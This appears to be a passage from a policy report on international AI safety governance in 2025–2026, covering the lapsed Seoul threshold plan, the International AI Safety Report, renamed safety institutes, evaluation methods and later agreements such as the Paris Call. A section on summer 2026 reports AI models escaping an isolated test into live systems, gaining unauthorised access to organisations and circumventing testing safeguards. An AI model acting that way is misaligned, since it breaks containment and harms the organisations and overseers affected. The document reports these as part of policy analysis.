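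Singh pointed out that developers were increasingly restricting access to their most capable models. Ravindran replied that only two countries control these models and that India should try to become the third if possible. If it couldn't, he said, it could bargain with access to its large market. He expected governments rather than companies to decide who gets access, so India would have to negotiate with other governments.

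A different agenda in February could have given India a chance to ask the American government and companies for early warnings or help protecting its systems, though it would not have given India a frontier model. According to Digital Watch, Eileen Donahoe, who spoke at the session on safety coordination, argued that middle powers and developing countries have influence over AI safety if they pool their resources and use their markets.

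Critics also say that the summits were a rare chance to bring the US, China and the leading companies together. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a scholar of AI governance, told the session on the European code that the heads of the leading companies say they would like to do more for safety but feel unable to because of competition and geopolitical pressure. He called this "a red alarm bell" and wanted governments to create conditions in which companies could coordinate, or even slow down "before critical points". He said Chinese developers must be included as equals.

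New Delhi was not an ideal place for cooperation on safety, since China sent so few people. Relations between the companies were also strained. When Modi had the executives on stage join hands for a photograph, Altman and Amodei did not hold each other's. In an interview in June, the journalist Emily Chang asked Amodei how anyone could trust such people to cooperate on existential risk. He blamed the incident on confusion on stage.

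The last objection is that leaders have limited time, and adding sessions and delegates doesn't give them more of it. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, worried before the summit that a broader agenda would dilute what had started at Bletchley. He told Transformer that any good consultant would advise a summit with seven topics to push one or two. *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) reports that, according to attendees, the New Delhi summit was open to far more people than earlier ones but drew fewer of the top government and business leaders who make policy.

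Lucia Velasco, who had studied the future of the summits, doubted that a large meeting could deal with frontier risk. She asked what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country that is far behind in AI. She and her colleagues have proposed a small track on advanced AI for the leading countries and companies, and a broad track on AI in the public interest. Separate tracks would protect time for frontier risk but bring back the exclusion that Iliadis and Adams criticised. Developing countries would need at least a few seats on the small track, because they would suffer from its failures too.

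Even Transformer, a newsletter that thought the series had strayed from its original purpose, expected New Delhi to be slightly better than Paris, because India had at least set up a working group on safety. One governance expert told Transformer that the most important thing was for the summits to continue, so that governments would have somewhere to meet if something went badly wrong.

### Companies had a roundtable and civil society did not

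Some critics were more concerned with who got to speak than with the balance between safety and development. IndiaAI's agenda for 19 February lists a "high-level CEO Roundtable" and a Leaders' Plenary, but no equivalent for civil society groups such as charities, campaigners and unions.

These groups were able to take part in the New Delhi summit. The digital rights group Access Now (2026) announced several events it would join that week, and non-profits helped launch the safety network for the Global South. But speaking on one of hundreds of panels is very different from meeting heads of government on the main day.

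Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation thought the summit was about optics and presenting Modi as a global leader, according to The Wire. The same article reports that homeless people living along a major Delhi road were forcibly evicted in the week before the summit.

AI Now Institute's *Introducing the Series*, written for a collection of essays about the summit, complains that such events use important ideas in ways that "dilute their meaning or co-opt their force". The essays cover open source, sovereignty and linguistic diversity, all of which the Indian organisers had promoted. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* makes the same criticism about sovereignty, which it argues becomes a marketing opportunity when a government builds essential services on a company's closed system that it cannot inspect.

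Brookings also says that sessions on "societal impact" were never central to the summits and now seem "fully sidelined". Yet society and social good had the most sessions of any of NanoBits' categories. As with frontier risk, though, a subject can have many sessions and still not be taken up at the leaders' meeting.

Ravindran corrected Singh on a point relevant to this criticism. Only governments and international organisations belonged to his working group, which wrote the summit's guidance on AI governance. Neither companies nor civil society groups were members. Company executives may have had influence elsewhere, but civil society groups had no roundtable to make up for their absence.

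## What became of the safety work begun at Bletchley and Seoul

At the first two summits, governments planned to agree on thresholds for severe risk from frontier AI, commissioned a recurring scientific report, and began to link their AI safety institutes. By late 2026 the threshold plan had lapsed, apparently without a joint proposal. The scientific report had reached its second edition without American backing, and the institutes were still working together, though their network had dropped "safety" from its name.

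### The thresholds ministers planned in Seoul

A threshold is a point, set in advance, beyond which a model needs extra safeguards. In the AI Seoul Summit ministerial statement of May 2024, 27 countries and the EU planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The UK government announced this as an agreement to develop shared thresholds, which sounds firmer than an ambition to develop proposals.

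Shared thresholds would have filled the largest gap in the promises companies made at the same summit, since each company sets its own limits. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four types of threshold.

| Type of threshold | What crosses it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power | Easy to measure, but only a rough guide to danger |
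| Capability | A model that can do something dangerous and lacks adequate safeguards | Tests may not reveal what the model can do |
| Red line | A model that can do something unacceptable, whatever its safeguards | Experts have no agreed definition |
| Risk | Harm above a set probability and severity | Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability |

A risk threshold is the most direct way to define what is too dangerous, and the hardest to apply. American aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely. Aviation experts have long records of flights and component failures to work from, but frontier models are new, have caused few recorded incidents and can do many different things, so there is little to base such a number on. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier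 AI*, some of the experts who discussed this in Paris objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

A capability threshold is easier to test, because an evaluator can give a model a set of tasks and score the results. But somebody still has to estimate how much a given level of capability adds to the chance of, say, a biological attack. The experts in Paris found this difficult, and said that uncertainty about it had led organisations to set thresholds in very different ways.

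### What happened to the plan

The OECD did some of the groundwork on thresholds. Schuett and colleagues, three of whom worked there, surveyed 166 experts in September and October 2024, asking how far they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds. Most thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that a company should tell the public if its model crosses one. They disagreed about how to justify a particular threshold and about what a company should do after a breach, besides disclosing it. The researchers didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, so the survey may make them look more popular than they are.

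At a November 2024 meeting summarised by the OECD (2025), some experts separated the question of how much risk a model creates, which is a matter of evidence, from the question of how much risk people should accept. The second question depends on values, so no survey or laboratory test can decide it. Governments had taken it on, at least in part, in Seoul.

The question of thresholds for frontier AI was not settled in Paris. Three days before the summit opened, Britain's AI Safety Institute and the OECD held an official side event on thresholds, with speakers from the EU's AI Office, Google DeepMind, Meta and the nuclear sector. The programme, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), cites the Seoul plan as background. The organisers ended with a list of open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, and invited anyone working on them to get in touch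 by email.

*AI risk thresholds*, written for the Paris summit by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, had urged governments to begin with interim thresholds. But as Transformer pointed out, the leaked draft of the summit's statement contained neither thresholds nor a plan to develop them. Transformer also reported that the summit's chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". The final text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, doesn't mention thresholds, and neither does the declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) a year later.

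No joint proposal from the 27 governments appears to be public. In August 2025, six months after the deadline, Schuett and colleagues still thought it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them.

The plan was ambitious for nine months' work, and the scientific difficulties were real. These difficulties better explain why governments had no good thresholds by February 2025 than why they set no new deadline. The Trump administration had taken office three weeks before the summit and the French hosts had other priorities, so the plan had lost much of its political support by the time it was due. The promise was a year overdue when India took it over, and India did nothing to revive it.

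Individual governments may have their own thresholds. In January 2026 a member of parliament in Britain, which started the summit series, asked whether the government had defined a level of dangerous capability, for instance in chemical or biological weapons, that would make it act. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) replied, in *Artificial Intelligence: Weapons of Mass Destruction*, that his department does not set thresholds in areas that belong to other departments. He named four departments that share responsibility for these weapons but did not say whether any of them had a threshold.

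In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but decided not to publish it, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The framework may well include thresholds, and there can be good security reasons to keep them secret. But the Seoul plan was meant to produce shared thresholds, and other governments can't adopt or challenge thresholds they haven't seen.

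### How the International AI Safety Report works

The scientific report has done much better. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. His team presented an interim version in Seoul and prepared the first full edition for Paris. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to the report and had full control over its content. Some news reports describe 100 experts from over 30 countries, which combines the number of contributors with the number of countries and organisations that nominated panel members.

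Sunak had wanted something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose member governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line. That process is slow and gives every government a chance to weaken the wording, but it makes the result hard for any of them to disown. Bengio's experts can write faster and more freely, but no government has to accept their findings.

The experts also make no policy recommendations, as the law blog Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes. This follows the OECD's experts, who called in 2024 for a clear separation between reports on the science and reports on what to do about it. Bengio's report covers how well safeguards work, but not how good they should be before a company releases a model, which the threshold plan was supposed to help decide.

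### Findings that moved closer to frontier risk

Bengio presented a draft of the first full edition to the OECD's experts in November 2024. It sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. His team had found technical ways to reduce these risks, but all of them had limitations. Experts differed on some of the dangers, mainly because they disagreed about how quickly AI would improve.

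The second International AI Safety Report had more evidence about how fast AI was improving. On the day it came out, a member of the House of Lords told the chamber that a key finding was that general-purpose AI was improving faster than expected. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the main conclusion is that risk is growing because safety practices can't keep up with what the models can do. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* adds that the dangers range from criminal or hostile use in cyberattacks to unreliability, and that companies manage them unevenly.

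The scope also narrowed, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, to "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems, with scenarios and forecasts to help officials prepare. So the scientists the summits had commissioned were concentrating more on safety while the summits themselves were broadening their agenda to skills, energy and development.

### Washington's refusal and New Delhi's silence

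On the day the second edition was published, TIME reported that the United States had decided not to back it. In Seoul, the US and other governments had resolved to "work together to advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk". The US had since changed presidents, and the refusal fits the new administration's dislike of international bodies that focus on risk.

It did not affect the findings, because no government controls the text, but it makes the findings easier to ignore in the country where most leading developers are based.

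The PR Newswire announcement, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), said the report's findings would "inform discussions" in New Delhi. They probably informed some, since Bengio spoke at the research symposium and at the session on the European code of practice. But governments did not mention the report in the New Delhi declaration or in the earlier Paris statement, even though the first full edition was written for the Paris summit. The last summit at which ministers formally supported it was Seoul.

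The report still rests on a 2023 mandate that neither of the last two declarations renewed. It has continued anyway, which suggests it doesn't need a mention in each communiqué. Its influence may depend more on national parliaments. The peer who raised it in the House of Lords wanted the government to set up a group of experts, led by the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, to study how fast AI was advancing. The UN now has its own scientific panel, which gives governments another source of advice.

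### What the renamed institutes do

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Bharadwaj, in the collection Singh introduced, writes that the American body now takes a more pro-innovation approach and prioritizes national security.

| Body | Name | Work on frontier risk |
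|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Security Institute since February 2025 | Studies security risks such as chemical and biological weapons, works with companies to understand their models, and advises on safeguards |
| US institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation since June 2025 | Tests models for national-security risks, including cyberattacks and biological threats |
| International network | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025 | Develops common methods for testing advanced models |
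| Indian institute | AI safety institute, still being set up at the time of the summit | Planned to develop tests and draft standards |

Not everyone changed their vocabulary. In 2026 the Canadian and Singaporean bodies were still called safety institutes.

In Britain, the institute's work seems to have narrowed with its new name but still to cover frontier risk. Narayan described its subject as emerging AI risks "with serious security implications" and pointed to its Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025. Loss of control also remains within its scope. A minister told the House of Lords that the risks the institute helps to identify would include "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence".

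In the summer of 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess its capabilities. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of their cyber capabilities.

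It is unclear how much of this the Center did. But examining a model while its developer holds back the general release is the kind of government testing that the Bletchley testing statement was meant to bring about. The same government's representative in New Delhi had complained about "risk-focused obsessions" a few months earlier, so its speeches were a poor guide to how it would act once a model looked dangerous to American security.

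The Bletchley governments had also planned to share test results with other countries where people would use the models. Nothing public suggests that the US government did so here. Ministries in Nairobi or Jakarta would have benefited from the delay if it led to better safeguards, but they had no say in the assessment.

### A network for measurement

The institutes' network has changed both its name and its stated purpose. In its founding mission statement, issued in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) looked forward to "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". Its members wanted to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest ways to reduce them.

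A year later the network's members met in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference. The new name followed on 8 December 2025, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025), and Britain became the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the "re-focus" to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American body had dropped "safety" from its own name six months earlier and may have preferred the new name, but the official explanation does not mention this.

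All ten founding members were still members in 2026: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Continued US membership is significant because the country was leaving many other international bodies.

The members' main achievement has been to agree on how to test models. Differences in method can change a result completely. Suppose two institutes test whether the same model can break into a computer network. One gives it a short instruction and a single attempt, while the other gives it hacking tools, detailed advice and 50 attempts. The second will probably report that the model is much more dangerous. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's best performance "elicitation".

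Both methods are valid. A test with little help may show what an ordinary user will encounter, while one with more help may show what a determined attacker could do. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that the members agreed evaluators should choose a method that suits the purpose of the test and explain what they did. The members also agreed that tests should allow for different languages and cultures, a need their joint test in ten languages had already shown.

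Later in 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on good practice, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for independent evaluators outside governments and AI companies, and covers choosing tests, getting the best performance out of a model, scoring answers and keeping records. The next guidance will focus particularly on AI agents, which are harder to test because they take many steps and use other software.

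Other questions remain open. The Canadian institute argued for being as open as possible about testing methods while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or get past a model's safeguards. The French institute advised evaluators with little money to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision.

These methods would work just as well for measuring how accurately a model translates a tax form. Participants in San Diego pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk, and left open whether evaluators should start from a theory of how a capability could lead to harm. The network's founders were clear about what the testing was for, but each member now decides that for itself, and those concerned about frontier risk can use the shared methods to study it.

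The Seoul statement of intent also mentioned monitoring harms and safety incidents together. The network's accounts of its work in 2026 don't describe any progress on that.

### India outside the network

The network planned to meet at the New Delhi summit to compare lessons and agree on priorities. The British institute's later account of the year's work mentions no results from New Delhi, and the declaration does not mention the network.

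India is not a member, and Kenya is the only member from the Global South. India therefore had no formal part in deciding how governments should test advanced models, even though it hosted the largest AI summit so far and did so on behalf of developing countries. It could have used the summit to ask for a place for itself or others, which would have fit its complaint that a few rich countries make the rules.

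The new guidance could still help, because anyone can read it and it would be an obvious addition to the Trusted AI Commons.

### Testing without an agreed limit

The missed threshold deadline, the new names and the US refusal to back the scientific report all came before the New Delhi summit, so the summit did not cause them. There is no evidence that governments made any of the later changes with the summit in mind, though they may have. It is more plausible that India could leave the safety work out of its declaration because the governments that started it no longer insisted on it.

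Political support weakened mostly for public, collective commitments, and much less for the capacity of individual governments to find out what a model can do. The US withdrew its backing from the shared report but intervened in the release of at least three models. Britain took on coordinating the network of institutes. The scientists' work still depends on politicians, because the institutes are government bodies and need continued funding.

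Before Paris, Velasco and colleagues had recommended regular contact between the summits and the institutes' network, so that leaders could draw on its technical knowledge. Neither of the two declarations since then provides for it, so while the institutes are getting better at measuring dangerous capabilities, their governments have not agreed on how to respond to a bad result. Two institutes could now run the same test on a model and get the same alarming score, yet one government might ask the developer to delay the launch while the other welcomed it.

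## Frontier risk in other negotiations during 2026

The next AI summit after New Delhi was not due until 2027, so governments that wanted to discuss frontier risk sooner did so at the G7, the United Nations, and a BRICS summit, and in talks between the United States and China. In November 2026, nine governments and a group of AI companies signed a declaration in Paris with more detailed promises on frontier models than any of the four summit declarations. None of these agreements appears to create a legal duty.

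### What raised the pressure

Anthropic developed its Mythos models to find flaws in software, and cybersecurity experts were worried about them by the time the G7 leaders met in June, according to Newstimes' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). B.T.'s Danish news report *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) says that Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and announced four days later that it was cutting off access. The company said the American government had demanded, on security grounds, that no foreigners use them.

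*BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (MK, 2026), a column in an Indian newspaper, lists incidents that followed over the summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. That is about one in 47,000, but companies run so many tests that even rare failures will happen. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software, two months before the Hugging Face incident.

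Dario Amodei of Anthropic then called for AI capabilities to advance more slowly so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed him. The incidents were real, but the leading companies might gain from a slowdown if it stopped others from catching up. MK warned that American and Chinese companies must not use a pause to preserve their lead.

They clearly influenced some heads of government. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal published on 21 September, the signatories wrote that they had recently seen AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities".

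### Where governments discussed frontier risk

| Forum | Who took part | What they agreed on frontier risk | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 summit, Evian, 15–17 June | G7 leaders, guests including India, and heads of AI companies | To have finance ministers discuss AI's risks and cyber experts share more information | No |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July | Open to all UN members and to other groups | A general discussion of AI governance | No |
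| UN scientific panel | Independent experts | Nothing, since it assesses evidence and does not negotiate | No |
| BRICS summit, New Delhi, September | Leaders of large emerging economies, including India and China | General support for safety and security, with no limits on development | No |
| Finnish-Norwegian appeal, 21 September | Leaders of about 20 countries and of the European Commission | To seek testing before release, independent evaluation and perhaps international oversight | No, though the signatories want binding measures |
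| UN Security Council meeting, 23 September | Council members, scientists and company heads | No agreement reported | No |
| US-China talks, September and November | The two governments | A dialogue, a channel for AI incidents, and general support for guardrails | Nothing binding announced |
| G7 digital ministers, online, 20 October | G7 members, the EU and the OECD | That they need a coordinated approach to risks and incidents | No |
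| Paris Call, 9 November | Nine governments and at least nine companies | To build common evaluations, share incident reports and be able to shut models down | No |

### Evian was about access as well as risk

The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, France, Japan, Italy, Britain and Germany, and the EU also attends. It has no formal powers and mainly helps its members coordinate their policies. Its leaders met in Evian, France, days after the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's best models. Euronews (2026) reported that this "loomed large" in the discussion, because allies realised they could suddenly lose access to the most advanced American technology.

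G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The scheme could improve safety by letting countries use a model like Mythos to find weak points in their hospitals and power grids before attackers did. It would also let Washington decide which countries to trust with access. European governments had come to Evian seeking checks on American dominance, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

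The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies joined the G7 leaders for a working session on the last day. They discussed access to frontier models and threats to national security, according to the G7 Research Group (2026) at the University of Toronto. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, noted that this was only the second time in the G7's 52 years that leaders had met business representatives in a formal summit session, after a meeting with internet executives in 2011. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, thought the companies took part as "quasi-diplomatic players", almost on a level with national leaders.

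The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has only one paragraph on frontier AI. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks, and asked a group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". Ministers could do what the leaders asked by holding a meeting. The statement does not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

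In a separate, more specific declaration, the G7's cybersecurity working group recognised that attackers could use AI to find vulnerabilities and automate their operations, according to CADE's *European Commission welcomes G7 declaration on AI and cybersecurity risks*.

### The UN let everyone speak

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. The General Assembly had created the Dialogue in 2025, along with an independent scientific panel. Unlike the G7, it is open to every UN member, including all those that had no part in the Bletchley testing statement, but negotiating anything precise is difficult in a meeting of that size.

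The scientific panel has no power over governments either. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs it and also leads the International AI Safety Report, so he advises governments through both.

On 23 September Bengio spoke alongside Altman and Amodei at a Security Council meeting on AI. The Council can impose legal duties on every UN member, although the United States, China and the other permanent members can each veto a resolution. The Council held this meeting to hear briefings, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises.

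Bengio wanted governments to agree on what counts as an AI incident and to set up a shared way to report incidents. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them aligned, monitored and safe. He also asked for secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other about new vulnerabilities.

Amodei told the meeting that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Most countries have already renounced these weapons by treaty, so they would give up little by agreeing. For the same reason, the ban would add little unless somebody could check compliance. Amodei also proposed systems for evaluating frontier models and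 verifying what countries do.

The day before, US President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would not accept any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and would encourage the technology, "not rein it in". Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Secretary-General Guterres called the same day for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight.

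Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, welcomed the week's calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation required practical solutions (Aguirre 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

### BRICS leaders returned to New Delhi

The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, met in New Delhi in September, seven months after the AI summit there. Its leaders called for access to AI, safety, security and international cooperation, especially for the Global South, and promised training in digital skills. MK complained that they treated safety as one item in a list and offered "no restraint on frontier development".

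Safety did at least return to the list of aims, after being absent from the February declaration. China also took a more active part than it had at the AI summit, to which it sent few people. At the BRICS meeting, Xi Jinping proposed cooperation on open-source AI and large language models. Such cooperation would widen access to the models but not necessarily make them harder to misuse.

### Washington and Beijing

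The United States and China discussed AI directly that autumn. After a summit in September, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel might help if, for example, an American company's agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, because officials in Beijing could ask Washington what had happened before treating it as an attack.

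Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this.

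These talks may be the most important of the year, because the two governments have authority over nearly all the leading developers. But outsiders can't yet tell what either side has promised, or whether anyone has used the incident channel.

### From the Finnish-Norwegian appeal to the Paris Call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their appeal on 21 September. At that point 22 leaders from 20 countries supported it, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). By the next day 21 countries and the European Commission supported it, and Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) described the leaders' main demands as mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body.

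Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* adds that the leaders wanted independent evaluations and more openness from companies. The oversight body they wanted would set common standards and help countries share information about incidents. Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia and South Africa joined. The United States, China, India, Britain, Japan, South Korea and France did not, at least at first. South Africa's support is notable because it had not endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

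A month later, the G7's digital ministers held an online meeting on AI security. The chair's statement covers unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or radiological weapons (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). This was much closer to the Bletchley agenda than the leaders' text from June was. The ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release. They also considered a high-level group to coordinate the G7's digital, financial, cybersecurity and diplomatic work, but did not decide to create one. The Americans took part, but the statement is the chair's account of the meeting and does not show that every member accepted each line.

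France then invited heads of government, company leaders and researchers to talks in Paris on 9 November. About 50 people joined in person or online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). Macron said the participants backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

The result was the Paris Call. The first version, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain had joined by the next day, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The published lists also include companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta, xAI or any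 Chinese company.

The signatories used stronger verbs than governments had in New Delhi. They "commit" to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and "agree" to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also recognised the role of the institutes' network, which neither of the last two summit declarations had mentioned. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

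Developers promised to be able to shut down models they control, even during training and internal use. This would cover an agent that misbehaves in a test before its release, but not a model that people have already downloaded, which the developer can no longer switch off. The signatories acknowledged that users can remove the safeguards from such models, and said only that dealing with this is important.

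CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, said the Paris Call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The text supports this criticism. The signatories set no deadlines, penalties or thresholds. Developers will support independent evaluations only "where appropriate and proportionate". They also promised strict compliance with national safety standards, but this requires nothing of them in a country that has no such standards.

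Still, the Paris Call was a remarkable change for France. At the country's own summit in 2025, the chief organiser had dismissed catastrophic risks as science fiction. Britain also continued the work, and three days after the Paris Call it agreed in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to cooperate with Norway on AI security and international governance.

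### India asked for access and common standards

India's language on safety changed after the New Delhi summit in February. Two months before it, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry had said that India was trying to move away from the emphasis on safety. At Evian, Modi said that safety, speed and efficiency should go together. IANS's *G7 Summit* (2026) lists his four suggestions: AI systems that are safe by design, common standards and testing frameworks, cooperation against deepfakes and cyber fraud, and benefits for the Global South.

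Modi also said all democratic countries should have access to AI models that can protect their critical infrastructure. The American restrictions on Mythos had just shown why this mattered to India, which has no comparable model. The word "democratic" would exclude China, although India usually speaks for developing countries whatever their form of government.

In July, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told the Global Dialogue in Geneva that India wanted AI to be "safe, secure, trustworthy, and inclusive", according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). He said that AI governance should preserve human oversight, uphold human rights and prevent misuse, and that the New Delhi summit had reflected these principles. The summit's declaration, however, does not contain the words "safe", "inclusive" or "human rights". Singh also called the Dialogue "a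 deciding forum" and said that developing countries must close their capacity gaps before they can take a meaningful part in governing AI.

India had moved towards common standards, but it did not accept limits on frontier development. It was not an initial signatory of Finland and Norway's appeal, and it is not on the published lists for the Paris Call. India may have disliked the wording or had little say in it. Its role could be limited, as at the G7's October meeting, where the organisers invited India, Brazil, Egypt, Kenya and South Korea only to the session on protecting young people online.

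Commentators in India wanted more done about frontier risk. MK proposed that India open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on a temporary slowdown. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, and governments would agree on capability thresholds that trigger more tests or a temporary halt. The proposal resembles the threshold plan that ministers made in Seoul and then let lapse. *The door is open* (2026), an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, urged India to use legislation to shape AI safety.

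The debate grew after 29 September, when Trump and leading technology firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact. Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) reported that industry experts wanted India to write its own framework, suited to its languages and to companies that mostly build applications. They wanted it to deal with deepfakes and cyberattacks but disagreed about whether voluntary measures would be enough. The views of these experts and columnists don't show that the government had changed its mind about binding rules.

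### Preparing for Geneva

Switzerland's record gives some clues about the 2027 summit. It co-chaired the New Delhi working group on inclusion. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Switzerland also works with the UN's telecommunications agency on AI for Good, a yearly meeting about useful applications. This experience would suit a summit with close links to the UN, but it is weak evidence of how much time Switzerland will give to frontier risk. Switzerland is not among the nine governments that signed the Paris Call.

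The Project Liberty Institute (2026), which works on technology governance, held a roundtable on the Swiss summit during the week of the New Delhi one. The head of the British foreign ministry's AI unit and a former French digital ambassador took part. Participants wanted more practical action and more room for people outside government to shape the programme. The institute also concluded from its week in New Delhi that audits, certification and oversight should accompany regulation. It did not single out frontier models, though audits could cover them, and the roundtable took place months before the summer's incidents.

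The most detailed plan for bringing frontier risk back into the summits, by Velasco and colleagues, predates the Paris summit of 2025. They proposed a summit with two tracks. Countries would qualify for the core track, on advanced AI, through criteria such as their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, experts or regulations. The leading companies would also join this track, perhaps as observers. Core members would choose future hosts two years ahead and set the core agenda, while the host would set the agenda for the broader track.

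The previous, current and next hosts would also plan together, an arrangement diplomats call a troika, so India would help plan the Geneva summit. A small permanent team would keep records and experienced staff from one summit to the next, and ministers and technical experts would meet between the annual summits.

The events of 2026 strengthened the case for these extra meetings. The Hugging Face incident came five months after New Delhi, and the series had no meeting where governments could discuss it. But the core track would need both the United States and China. Now that they have their own dialogue, they may see little reason to discuss sensitive matters in front of others, and Washington might see a permanent team as the start of the global governance it rejects. Britain also wants to take AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026),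 so Geneva will have to compete with the G20.

### Did New Delhi's agenda push frontier risk elsewhere?

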